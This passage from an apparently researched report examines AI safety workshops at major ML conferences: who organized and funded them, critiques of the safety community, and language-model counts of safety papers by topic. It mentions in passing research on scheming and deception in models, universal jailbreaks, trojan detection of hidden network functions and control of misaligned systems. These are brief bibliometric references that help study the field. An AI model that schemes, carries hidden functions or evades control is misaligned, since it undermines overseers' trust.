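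Lee and Arcuschin Moreno mention safety once, as one of two reasons why the subject matters. They say that the lack of understanding "causes significant issues for safety and scientific understanding", and that anyone who has trained or used a neural network has probably wondered how it works. Under the counting rule applied to ICLR 2025, such a mention is background, so the workshop would stay out of the narrow count even if its description were considered along with its title.

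The organizers said little about safety, but it may still have been important to them. Nanda's team says its priority is making AGI go well, and Gao's first example of a question worth answering is whether a model is scheming. The organizers may have thought that a neutral description would attract more people, or that the safety motive was too familiar to need stating.

Interpretability also attracts researchers whose work has little connection to safety. The NeurIPS program for 7 December 2025 included a second workshop on the subject, CogInterp, whose organizers wanted to describe what models do in the terms of cognitive science and invited psychologists, linguists and philosophers of mind. A year earlier, a NeurIPS workshop on interpreting and steering models listed 33 posters, and only three of the titles, on toxicity, self-alignment and deceptive reasoning, clearly concern safety or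 alignment. Others are about semantic search, forecasting models and generating new views of an object. In their 2026 *Call for Papers*, the organizers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on models of language held outside the three conferences, look to psychology, linguistics and neuroscience for methods.

Even some safety researchers doubt that interpretability belongs with their work. In a comment on the pragmatic essay, a writer who is evidently Hendrycks says he left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* because he was skeptical of the mechanistic kind, and calls the disappointment of Nanda's team foreseeable. The exclusion was only partial, since both the paper and the 2022 workshop's call included inspecting a model's internal workings under monitoring.

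The trend in workshop titles depends heavily on whether interpretability is counted as safety. Four NeurIPS workshop titles refer to interpretability in 2026, and without them that year's broad count falls from 18% of the program to 14%. The count was 10% in 2022, when no title referred to it. Interpretability therefore accounts for about half of the apparent growth in safety-themed workshops at NeurIPS over those four years, although the organizers of the mechanistic series, at least, hardly mention safety. The same decision affects any count of safety papers in the main tracks.

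## Who organized and paid for the workshops

The calls for the mechanistic interpretability workshops contained little about safety, although at least one organizer cared deeply about it. Knowing who employed and funded the organizers can reveal motives that aren't in a call, but the conferences publish only part of this information. NeurIPS lists the organizers of the Machine Learning Safety and SoLaR workshops by name but doesn't give their employers.

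The counts below classify people by their main job at the time, and students by their university. Someone with two real jobs, such as a professor who also works for a company, counts once under each.

### The five organizers of 2022

Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini organized the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety. Song and Steinhardt were professors at Berkeley. Krakovna worked at DeepMind and Carlini at Google, two companies with the same parent company.

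Hendrycks is harder to place. The abstract for his talk *ML Safety* lists him under Berkeley, where he had just finished his doctorate, but he writes in it that he had become director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit. By the rule above, he counts under the nonprofit. Counting him under Berkeley would give three academics and nobody from a safety organization, which would be misleading about who was behind the workshop.

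Song and Steinhardt had supervised Hendrycks's doctorate. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Hendrycks, Carlini and Steinhardt had co-written a year earlier, set out the workshop's four topics, so the agenda came from three of its five organizers. The team was a strong one for a NeurIPS proposal because the conference considers organizers' experience. Carlini was well known for breaking other researchers' defenses against attacks, which would have given robustness researchers a reason to take the workshop seriously even if they had never heard of x-risk.

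EvalEval, a NeurIPS workshop on evaluating AI systems, is a useful comparison from outside the safety community. It publishes the affiliations of its ten organizers and 22 additional contributors. Its subject is close to safety, but it falls outside the narrow count.

| Affiliation | Machine Learning Safety 2022 | EvalEval organizers | EvalEval contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| University or academic institute | 2 | 5 | 12 |
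| Google, DeepMind or OpenAI | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Other AI company | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Nonprofit | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Independent or not stated | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 22 |

All four company employees among EvalEval's organizers worked at Hugging Face, three of them in policy jobs. The nonprofits among its contributors included the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, both of which study the effects of AI on society. Both workshops involved companies and nonprofits as well as academics, but the mix of organizations differed, and the developers of the most capable models had a larger share in the safety workshop.

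No government researcher helped to organize the 2022 workshop, which is unsurprising because the first government AI safety institutes date from November 2023.

### SoLaR's twelve organizers

Most of the twelve organizers NeurIPS lists for SoLaR in 2023 came from universities, and no company had more than one person on the team. David Krueger ran a research group at Cambridge, and Jakob Foerster ran one at Oxford. Samuel Bowman was a professor at New York University who also worked at Anthropic. Roberta Raileanu worked at Meta and Su Lin Blodgett at Microsoft Research. The other seven were Alan Chan, Xin Chen, Usman Anwar, Yawen Duan, Kawin Ethayarajh, Robert Kirk and Laura Ruis, several of them doctoral students.

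Three of SoLaR's twelve organizers had contributed to the 2022 Machine Learning Safety workshop, though none of that workshop's five organizers helped to organize SoLaR. Krueger and Bowman had both given talks there. Krueger was also an author on five accepted papers, and Bowman on the one about debate. Duan had co-authored two papers, on the fragility of learned reward functions and on beating Go programs.

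Blodgett, by contrast, was known for work on bias in language technology, including criticism of how other researchers had studied it. The invited speakers were similarly mixed. Deborah Raji spoke about evaluating real-world harms, Andy Zou about universal jailbreaks, and the economist Anton Korinek about economic disruption. Diyi Yang spoke about culture, Yejin Choi about privacy and pluralistic values, and Owain Evans about whether models can reason without writing out their steps.

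*Whose Safety?* and other recent work treat safety and ethics research as separate communities, but the experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) mostly blamed the separation on a lack of access to each other's knowledge and people. One participant said it was hard to connect experts in human-centered AI with people who wanted to learn about it. An organizer list that includes both Blodgett and Krueger gives each community someone to contact. It probably also helps with recruiting reviewers, since organizers can more easily find them among people they already know.

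Equal billing doesn't guarantee equal influence, however. Participants in the same study liked cross-disciplinary meetings such as the one held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), but felt that safety still outweighed ethics there. One explained that "the safety groups have money and presence". Of SoLaR's 60 accepted papers, 17 were on bias and governance, so ethics researchers did take part, but only they could say whether they felt welcome.

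### Repeat organizers

Seventeen different people held the 17 organizer positions at the Machine Learning Safety workshop and the first SoLaR workshop. Repeat organizers would have suggested that a small group was responsible for the growth in safety workshops. People overlap only when speakers, authors and hosts of other events are also counted. Krueger was active in all of these roles between late 2022 and late 2023.

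Nanda helped organize the first two mechanistic interpretability workshops, but ICML lists only Lee and Arcuschin Moreno as organizers for 2026. That list may name only the people who submitted the proposal, so it doesn't show that the committee shrank or that Nanda left.

ICLR prefers not to repeat organizers and ICML prefers newer workshop series, which also encourages turnover. A small, stable group of safety researchers would therefore have had to bring in new colleagues to keep getting proposals accepted. Senior researchers also have a reason to hand the work to students, because organizing a NeurIPS workshop helps a student's CV.

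The difference between a team of five, mostly senior, and a team of twelve with many students isn't enough to show a trend. The two workshops had different aims, and a team that wants to cover philosophy, law and machine learning needs more people. Tracing how the mix of organizers changed would require the affiliations of every team in the narrow count, year by year, including the many teams whose members have since changed jobs.

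### Prize money and sponsors

The largest known sum is the $100,000 in prizes at the Machine Learning Safety workshop. Hendrycks, posting as Dan H, announced the prizes on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. He didn't say who provided the money.

The most likely funder of the prizes is CAIS, whose director was one of the workshop's five organizers. CAIS lists the workshop among its past projects but doesn't state how much it spent, and NeurIPS credits only the five individuals. If CAIS did pay for the prizes, its director represented a funder and also helped organize the meeting that awarded them. Many academic prizes work this way, and the four other organizers didn't work for CAIS. Still, half the prize money went to authors for discussing the risk that CAIS exists to reduce, and applicants would have wanted to know who provided it.

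The workshop was one of several ways in which CAIS approached established conferences in 2022. Its list of past projects also includes these:

- The Trojan Detection Competition at NeurIPS asked how hard it is to find hidden functions in a network when the functions are designed to stay hidden.
- The Adversarial Robustness Prizes at ECCV, a computer-vision conference, rewarded three papers on attacks that go beyond the usual tiny changes to an image, such as changes that people can see or that the defender has not anticipated.

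In both cases, researchers could take part without accepting any claim about extinction. A specialist in image recognition could win the ECCV prize with the kind of paper the conference already published.

CAIS's current projects include a textbook, a fellowship, free access to a computing cluster, and SafeBench, a competition for new ways of measuring AI risks. SafeBench offers $250,000 in prizes, five of $20,000 and three of $50,000. Each of the larger prizes equals the total that the 2022 workshop offered for best papers. None of CAIS's current projects is a conference workshop. CAIS doesn't explain the change. It may have decided that prizes and computing power do more for research than a one-day meeting, or that enough other people were organizing workshops by then.

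Later workshops seem to have run on much less money. The first mechanistic interpretability workshop paid out $1,750. EvalEval's acknowledgments list its organizers, its contributors and the NeurIPS community but no sponsor. A workshop can be cheap because the host conference provides the room and the audience, and the organizers and reviewers are unpaid. The usual extra expenses are speakers' travel and student grants, and safety workshops without prizes may have received money for these with no public record of it.

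Funders can also support a workshop indirectly by paying its organizers. Hendrycks reports that he had research fellowships from the US government and from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on AI safety. Google paid Carlini, and DeepMind paid Krakovna. This money gave the organizers more time for the workshop, but a list of sponsors would omit it and so understate how much philanthropists and AI companies contributed.

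### Events beside the conferences

Safety researchers also met around the conferences without presenting papers. *AI Safety Unconference NeurIPS 2022* (2022), the organizers' description of a one-day event held alongside the conference, lists moderated discussion groups, one-on-one conversations and short talks. In an unconference, participants largely decide on the day what to discuss. The organizers invited anyone interested in any aspect of AI safety, from technical problems to governance.

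The ML Safety Social was part of the conference itself. Trustworthy ML Resources' *NeurIPS 2022* (2022) names Krueger and Orpheus Lummis as the hosts and lists a two-hour slot. NeurIPS (2022) describes it as a semi-structured meetup in the New Orleans convention center where people could meet authors whose papers they had read and look for collaborators. The Workshop on Machine Learning Safety, held more than a week later, was online only, so people who had traveled to New Orleans could meet in person at the social and the unconference but not at the workshop.

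ICLR had a similar social in 2024. ICLR describes the social's purpose as discussion among researchers, practitioners and policymakers who want safer AI. The hosts welcomed both established safety researchers and people curious about "the intersection of AI and ethics", a wider invitation than the one in New Orleans, which was for people working on or interested in AI safety.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research, has held its own Alignment Workshops in New Orleans just before NeurIPS 2023, in Vienna just before ICML 2024 and in Singapore just before ICLR 2025. People attend by invitation. Because the workshops are in the conference cities, guests do not need to make a separate trip, and the hosts can reach researchers who would not travel overseas just for a safety meeting.

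Invitation-only meetings and workshops with an open call tend to draw different people. A doctoral student with no contacts in the field who finds that a popular safety method fails can submit a four-page paper to a workshop, where the reviewers may not know her name. If they like the paper, she gets a poster and a listing in a public program. She is unlikely to be invited to a private meeting, because the hosts invite people they have heard of. A well-known professor who doubts the whole subject probably won't submit a paper to a safety workshop, but he might accept an invitation to spend a day with colleagues he respects, especially if nobody will quote him.

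The two formats therefore attract different people and leave different evidence. A workshop team has to persuade the conference's chairs that its topic and speakers deserve a place on the program, and most teams publish the papers they accept. The hosts of a private meeting answer only to their funders. They can discuss unpublished results or dangerous capabilities more freely, but an outsider can't tell whom they turned away. If the professor later supervises a safety paper that reaches the main track, the private meeting may deserve some credit, but a count of workshop papers wouldn't show it.

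### Ahmed's study of the safety community

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang have most closely examined whether all these events belong to a single recruitment effort. *Whose Safety?* cites their working paper of November 2023, *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*. An epistemic community is a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

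*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, gives a fuller account of the work. They analyze how the community forms and spreads its ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They trace its central ideas to effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a moral priority. They argue that the different groups interested in these ideas have merged into one community, in which recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other.

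This study mostly covered the community's public activity. Ahmed and colleagues also interviewed people for a separate project on the daily work of alignment researchers. CITP, the Princeton center where the team worked, described the two projects together when Ahmed presented them there.

Ahmed and colleagues begin their account of recruitment with an imagined computer science student who wants to use her skills ethically. She joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and chooses a career in reducing AI risk. She ends up building language models at a technology company and reading safety papers from the forums in her spare time. They say that this approximates a real path. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that recruits tended to come from computer science, engineering, statistics and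 mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. Career advisers in the movement had told them that AI safety was important, tractable and neglected. Ahmed thinks it is no longer neglected because it has received so much money.

The community's norms also differ from those of a conference. Ahmed told Overthink that its members post research on forums without peer review and quickly build on each other's posts because they think the matter is urgent. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on Ahmed and colleagues to argue that members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and that a close-knit group with its own jargon risks becoming a monoculture in which nobody challenges shared assumptions. As a remedy, it proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials and let outsiders verify their claims.

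Ahmed's own criticisms go further. She thinks the community defines safety so loosely that it is hard to point to any measurable success, and she would like its leading figures to explain what society stands to lose if they are wrong. She also objects that their focus on speculative dangers takes policymakers' time away from everyday harms. She called watermarking a valuable technical fix but doubted that such ordinary work needs a story about saving humanity.

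Several features of the 2022 workshop fit her account. Its organizers offered prizes, one of the four mechanisms she describes, and advertised on an effective altruist forum. Ahmed and colleagues also say that the money committed to the movement by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, helped bring its ideas into the mainstream that year. His foundation's Future Fund strengthened many of the community's organizations before FTX went bankrupt.

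But their method makes the community look more unified than it may be. Ahmed told Overthink that the team started from the Future Fund when looking for people who do safety work. That funder had a strong commitment to effective altruism, so the search was likely to find effective altruists and miss researchers who submit papers on topics such as adversarial patches to a NeurIPS workshop. Ahmed's interviews also complicate the thesis. She found most of the people earnest, and some neither identified as effective altruists nor believed in longtermism. The paper doesn't examine comparable communities in depth. Many scientific specialties have tight networks, private vocabularies and a reliance on reputation, so it is hard to know which of these features are peculiar to AI safety.

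The organizers, by contrast, said they wanted to reach researchers across machine learning. CAIS likewise describes its events as supporting the existing research community and lowering barriers for newcomers. On this account, the workshop countered insularity by presenting safety research to people with no stake in the movement.

Hendrycks's forum post explains how academic workshops work, which NeurIPS regulars would already know, and links to an introduction to the machine-learning field. He seems to have been teaching forum readers how to take part in academic research while also paying academics to read about x-risk. That is recruitment in Ahmed's sense, but it also pushed people from the forums toward outside review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual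 ecosystem, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths.

The 2022 paper list shows that the workshop reached mainstream researchers, as its organizers claimed. Micah Goldblum, for instance, co-authored six accepted papers, on subjects such as privacy attacks, bias in face identification and unbalanced training data. Ezgi Korkmaz wrote five alone, mostly on the robustness of reinforcement learning. It is much less clear that the workshop changed what such researchers worked on. Machine-learning conferences already welcomed these topics, and both researchers could have submitted their papers without adopting any of the organizers' views about the future.

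## Counts of safety papers in the main tracks

The main tracks accept far more safety papers than they did in 2022, though it is unclear how much the workshops changed what researchers worked on. The conferences publish every accepted paper, but it is hard to decide which ones are about safety, and researchers who have tried to count them have reached quite different totals.

### Sorting 69,290 papers

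The most detailed count is in *Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, who argue that AI safety research ignores harm to Black people. They collected the main-track papers that ten venues accepted from 2020 to 2025 and kept the 69,290 with a usable abstract. Four of the venues are machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three cover language processing, and three cover ethics, including FAccT and AIES.

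A language model read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes according to its main focus:

- AI safety is research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. The dangers it addresses are misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, including help with building weapons of mass destruction.
- AI ethics covers harms to people and groups, including unaccountable decisions.
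- Reliability is robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or already deployed models.
- General machine learning is everything else.

Silva and Oduro took their definition of safety from the published safety policies of leading AI developers and from the field's research agendas. They deliberately chose a narrow definition because it determines which risks oblige those companies to act. Hendrycks's four headings are much broader and include all robustness research. Printed patches that mislead object detectors were a typical subject at the 2022 workshop, but Silva and Oduro would classify work on them as reliability.

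Borderline cases needed further rules. Papers on attacks against large language models or agents count as safety, but papers on attacks against narrow vision models count as reliability. Interpretability papers count as safety if they give general insight into how models represent things or reason, even when they study a toy model. Papers on social bias in language models count as ethics, unless they treat it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models.

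The classification had two stages. In the first, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash screened every paper. It was instructed to choose safety or ethics when unsure, since a relevant paper dropped at this point would not reach the second stage. It kept 3,172 papers as safety and 5,202 as ethics.

In the second stage, another version of the model reread these papers with a much longer prompt that included worked examples. It rated how central the safety or ethics concern was to each paper, from 1 (a side note) to 3 (the primary goal). Silva and Oduro discarded the papers rated 1, which left 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

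### How far to trust the labels

Silva and Oduro checked the labels by having Gemma 4, a model from a different family, repeat both stages on samples of the papers. The two models agreed on whether a paper should pass in 98% of cases in the first stage and 85% in the second.

Some of that agreement is due to chance, so Silva and Oduro also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.89 for the first stage but only 0.46 for the second. About 77% of the papers pass the second stage, so two raters who each passed 77% at random would agree about 65% of the time. An alternative measure better suited to such lopsided ratings gives 0.79. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the second-stage label is their weakest.

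One of them then judged the cases where the models disagreed. On the second-stage decision, she sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. On the first-stage decision, she sided with Gemma in 18 of 30, each time because the original model had kept an irrelevant paper. The first stage was designed to err in that direction. But she was the only judge, and she did not look at papers on which the models agreed, so she could not have found mistakes that both made.

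### Growth in number and in share

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* is a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. It covers only NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR but includes 2026. It also uses a language model to classify papers based on their titles and abstracts. The table shows both counts, and a dash means the evidence is missing.

| Year | Ten venues: accepted | Safety | Share | Three conferences: accepted | Safety | Share |
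|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 8,302 | – | – | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 8,633 | – | – | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | – | – | – | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% |

The ten venues accepted 126 safety papers in 2021 and 2022 together, judging by the six-year total.

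Some of this growth came from the venues accepting more papers overall. In 2020, 34 of the 6,946 accepted papers were about safety. At that share, the ten venues would have accepted about 99 safety papers in 2025, but they accepted 1,282. The 38-fold increase is therefore the product of a 2.9-fold increase in accepted papers and a 13-fold increase in safety's share. For the three conferences, the same calculation can start from 2022, the year of the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety. At the 2022 share, ICLR and ICML would have accepted about 115 safety papers in 2026, but they accepted 999.

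The totals used in this calculation seem sound. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025), a study of how AI conferences have grown, lists 4,036 NeurIPS papers and 2,261 ICLR papers for 2024, while Silva and Oduro report 4,034 and 2,260.

The 13-fold figure is less reliable because it depends on the second stage. Silva and Oduro report that the first-stage share of safety papers was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the final share in every year, which they rightly take as evidence that the trend is real. But adding 1.5 points to the shares for the first and last years gives growth from about 2% to about 8%, which is only fourfold. The increase is roughly six percentage points either way, so that is the safer figure to quote.

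The share of safety papers grew most, in proportional terms, between 2023 and 2024. Authors submitted papers for the 2024 meetings from September 2023 onwards, when chatbots had been in wide use for most of a year. Between 2022 and 2023, just after the first safety workshop, the share at the three conferences rose by only half a percentage point. The timing fits the spread of chatbots at least as well as the influence of workshops.

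*How much of ML research is about AI safety* also reports that safety's share is similar at the three conferences, so the pooled figures are a reasonable guide to each. Its results agree closely with Silva and Oduro's count, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because both use almost the same four classes and models from the same company, DeepSeek, and so probably make many of the same mistakes.

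### What the accepted papers are about

In both counts, each safety paper appears under one main topic. The first column of figures covers the ten venues from 2020 to 2025, and the second covers the three conferences from 2019 to 2026.

| Topic | Ten venues | Three conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 657 |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 286 |
| Alignment training | 398 | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 298 |
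| Safeguards, such as filters on a model's output | 124 | 199 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't easily check) | 113 | 164 |
| Evaluations of harm and trustworthiness | 91 | – |
| Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) | 37 | 27 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 34 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 55 |
| Control (limiting the damage a misaligned system could do) | 2 | 9 |
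| Biorisk | 1 | 3 |
| Other | 81 | 139 |
| Total | 2,182 | 2,328 |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers at the ten venues. Scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biorisk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Silva and Oduro point out that the field uses these catastrophic risks to make its case to the public. The same four topics account for 101 papers (4.3%) at the three conferences, in a count that includes 2026.

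The count of 28 probably understates the research on such risks. Each paper has only one main topic, so a method for detecting scheming from a model's internal activity could well count as interpretability. Silva and Oduro also left out datasets-and-benchmarks tracks, the obvious place to submit a new test for dangerous capabilities. But even three times as many papers would be a small part of the total.

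Interpretability matters less to this trend than to the count of workshop titles, where it accounted for about half of the growth at NeurIPS between 2022 and 2026. Interpretability and monitoring made up 56% of the safety papers at the ten venues in 2020 and 33% in 2025. Excluding both topics, the number of safety papers still grew from about 15 (0.2%) to about 865 (4.3%) over that period.

Research that attacks or constrains models grew faster, from 18% of safety papers to 60%. Silva and Oduro attribute the shift to the field's move towards large language models. The number of agent foundations papers changed little, from six of 34 safety papers to about eight of 1,282. Silva and Oduro say the area almost disappeared because its share fell from 18% to 0.6%, but the share fell because the rest of the field grew.

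*How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, whereas Silva and Oduro found that interpretability dominated in 2020. The most likely reason is that the two classifiers used different boundaries between safety and ordinary robustness. With only about 30 safety papers a year, classifying a few differently could change which topic is largest.

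### Who wrote the papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* also searched the safety papers for ties to a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders, and found them in about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers. MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, led the most papers (48), and Google DeepMind employees wrote or co-wrote 107. Open Philanthropy, which also funded Hendrycks, is thanked in 120.

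In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link of this kind, but in 2026 only 150 (16%) of the 954 papers that could be searched did. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, far too few to explain the fall. Most of the growth therefore seems to have come from researchers with no visible connection to the organized safety community. Some may have learned about the subject at a workshop and others through their work on language models, but a paper's acknowledgments would rarely show which.

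### Whose harms count as safety

Silva and Oduro made their count to test an argument. They begin with the cultural theorist Sylvia Wynter, who holds that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white, middle-class man, as if he stood for all human beings. They infer that a field which sets out to protect humanity also decides whose suffering is a catastrophe and whose is merely bias. They derived three predictions and said in advance what would refute each one:

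- Research on racial harm would stay out of the venues that publish safety research.
- Safety researchers would draw their evidence from models, and seldom from people or deployed systems.
- Abstracts would describe racial harm in the language of ethics, even when a safety measure caused it.

The three ethics venues published 2.5% of all the papers but 55% of the 254 papers that focused on race. Only three of those 254 papers described the harm in terms of safety in their abstracts. Among safety papers, 1.1% included a study of people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named a Black community.

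This result is partly due to the definitions. A paper on racial bias in a language model normally counts as ethics, so most papers mainly about race were already excluded from the safety class when mentions of race in safety papers were counted. Silva and Oduro concede that their finding that race research is classified as ethics is "partly true by construction", and say they rely on measures that do not depend on the labels: how often safety papers mention race, which words abstracts use for racial harm, and where race-focused papers appear.

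The first of these looks only at papers labeled safety, so it depends on the labels. It still shows that researchers who study harmful output hardly ever mention race in their abstracts, even as one harm among several. The vocabulary test ignores the labels, but it is hard to write about racial discrimination without words like "bias" and "fairness", which are typical of ethics papers.

The evidence on venues is the strongest because it does not depend on how safety is separated from ethics. The four machine-learning conferences account for 76% of all papers but published only 30 race-focused ones. However, this applies to everything those conferences accept, not just their safety papers. Their ethics papers also tend to be technical, and almost half of those at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy.

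A similar problem affects the finding that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Ethics research is by definition about such harm. The model's instructions also excluded abstracts that mentioned only catastrophic risk or generic "harmful content", so an abstract about preventing human extinction might not have counted.

The best support for the argument comes from a handful of papers on the side effects of safety measures. These papers found that filters for toxic language and training meant to make models harmless can treat some racial groups worse, especially speakers of African American English. They presented the results as ethics research, so a developer who read only safety papers could miss a known fault in a safety tool, regardless of how the papers are classified.

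### Why another study counted more safety papers

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines how closely safety and ethics researchers work together. It starts with 102,329 papers from 12 venues between 2020 and 2025, but leaves out the 2025 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML because their official proceedings weren't yet available.

They first searched titles and abstracts for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. In a test, the search found 91% of known safety papers and 80% of known ethics papers, but it also returned many irrelevant ones. They then asked the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash whether each paper's main contribution was to either field, and kept 6,442 of the 11,831 papers. Two people who checked 120 of the model's decisions each agreed with more than 90% of them.

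Finally, Roytburg and Miller labeled the papers by the keywords they contained. They found 2,874 with only safety keywords, 2,959 with only ethics keywords, and 609 with both.

Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 safety papers, more than Silva and Oduro's 2,182, even though they had no papers from NeurIPS or ICML in 2025, when safety's share was highest. Most of the difference comes from the definition of safety. Roytburg and Miller told the model that safety means making advanced systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended, and they treated explainability as part of safety.

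Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's on the 4,317 papers that appeared in both collections. The labels matched for 81% of the ethics papers. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva and Oduro labelled 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics.

The 31% follows directly from the definitions. The 32% is more worrying, because even a broad view of safety should exclude general machine learning. Silva and Oduro say that these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to avoid actions its data do not cover. If so, Roytburg and Miller's model should have removed many of these papers.

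A keyword search also misses papers. Based on the percentages in the comparison, only about 680 of the 3,172 papers that passed Silva and Oduro's first stage as safety papers are among those 4,317. Some of the others are absent because the 2025 meetings are missing or because their titles did not match, but many probably contained none of the 216 keywords.

Roytburg and Miller also give separate figures for the three conferences, though for safety and ethics combined:

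| Conference | Papers collected | After keyword search | After language model | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020–2024 | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 6.7% |
| ICML 2020–2024 | 7,979 | 449 | 406 | 5.1% |
| ICLR 2020–2025 | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 5.7% |

NeurIPS seems to have the largest share of safety papers, but the model rejected 47% of the papers the keywords had found there and only 2% of those at ICLR. There is no obvious reason for ICLR to have so few false matches, so differences of about a percentage point between the conferences mean little.

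### Broader definitions still

For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They read the candidates and kept 383 whose authors had a clear safety motive. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as mislabeled training data. Silva and Oduro would have put much of this group under reliability. The smallest group concerned undesirable behavior, including work on agents that accept correction.

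Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh defend the broad definition because they see AI safety as a continuation of the work engineers have long done on aircraft and medicines. They worry that tying it to existential risk will exclude people who work on safety for other reasons and create resistance to safety measures among those who find extinction implausible. These are good reasons to welcome robustness researchers at a safety workshop, but the broad definition is poorly suited to measuring change since 2022, because research on noisy data was common at these conferences long before then.

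Growth seems to be smaller for wider categories. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts papers on responsible AI, which also covers topics such as fairness and privacy. It found 992 at leading AI conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, an increase of 29%. Accepted papers at Silva and Oduro's ten venues increased by 35% in the same year. The two sets of conferences may differ, but responsible AI as a whole may have gained no share of papers while safety's share more than doubled.

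### How separate safety and ethics researchers are

Some of the growth in safety research could have come from ethics researchers who moved into the subject. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in their collection. Of these collaborations, 83.1% were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. For safety researchers alone the figure was 73.5%, and for ethics researchers it was 68.2%. If people had paired at random in the same proportions, about half of the collaborations would have been between safety and ethics.

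The separation between the specialists is real, but more than half of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both fields, so they would be neither purely safety nor purely ethics researchers. The three percentages are consistent only if every collaboration is within safety, within ethics or between the two, so the calculation must either omit the mixed authors or assign each of them to one field.

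Roytburg and Miller also argue that the link between the fields depends on very few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers. The 1% of authors with the most collaborators, about 46 people, were on 58% of these chains, and the top 5% were on 88%. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figures were still 53% and 86%. A few authors connect almost everyone in the network, so their importance is weak evidence about the gap between the two fields.

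A chain of at most five collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. It connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are less closely connected to one another than to safety researchers.

Co-authors often share a laboratory or supervisor, so any two specialties would probably show some separation. Roytburg and Miller did not compare safety and ethics with another pair of subjects, such as robotics and language processing, so it is hard to say whether 83% is unusual. They also warn that co-authorship misses other kinds of influence, such as researchers reading and citing each other's work.

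As a remedy, Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together and that use mixed review panels. SoLaR had already tried a looser version, with separate reviewers for social science work. Its papers were non-archival, so one co-written by a safety researcher and an ethicist would not have added a link to Roytburg and Miller's network.

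### What the counts leave out

None of the counts includes preprints, company reports or papers from non-archival workshops. Papers from the 2022 safety workshop and SoLaR are therefore missing unless their authors later published them elsewhere. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they had not been peer-reviewed and because many later appear at a conference and would be counted twice. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* acknowledges that much safety work appears only in such sources, and treats its figures as a measure of how far safety has entered machine learning, not of the size of the safety field.

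Silva and Oduro exclude datasets-and-benchmarks tracks, but Roytburg and Miller probably include the one at NeurIPS. Roytburg and Miller have about 1,250 more NeurIPS papers for 2020 to 2024, and that track is the most likely source of the difference. Many safety papers introduce tests of model behavior, so excluding that track probably lowers the count of safety papers more than the count of papers on theoretical subjects.

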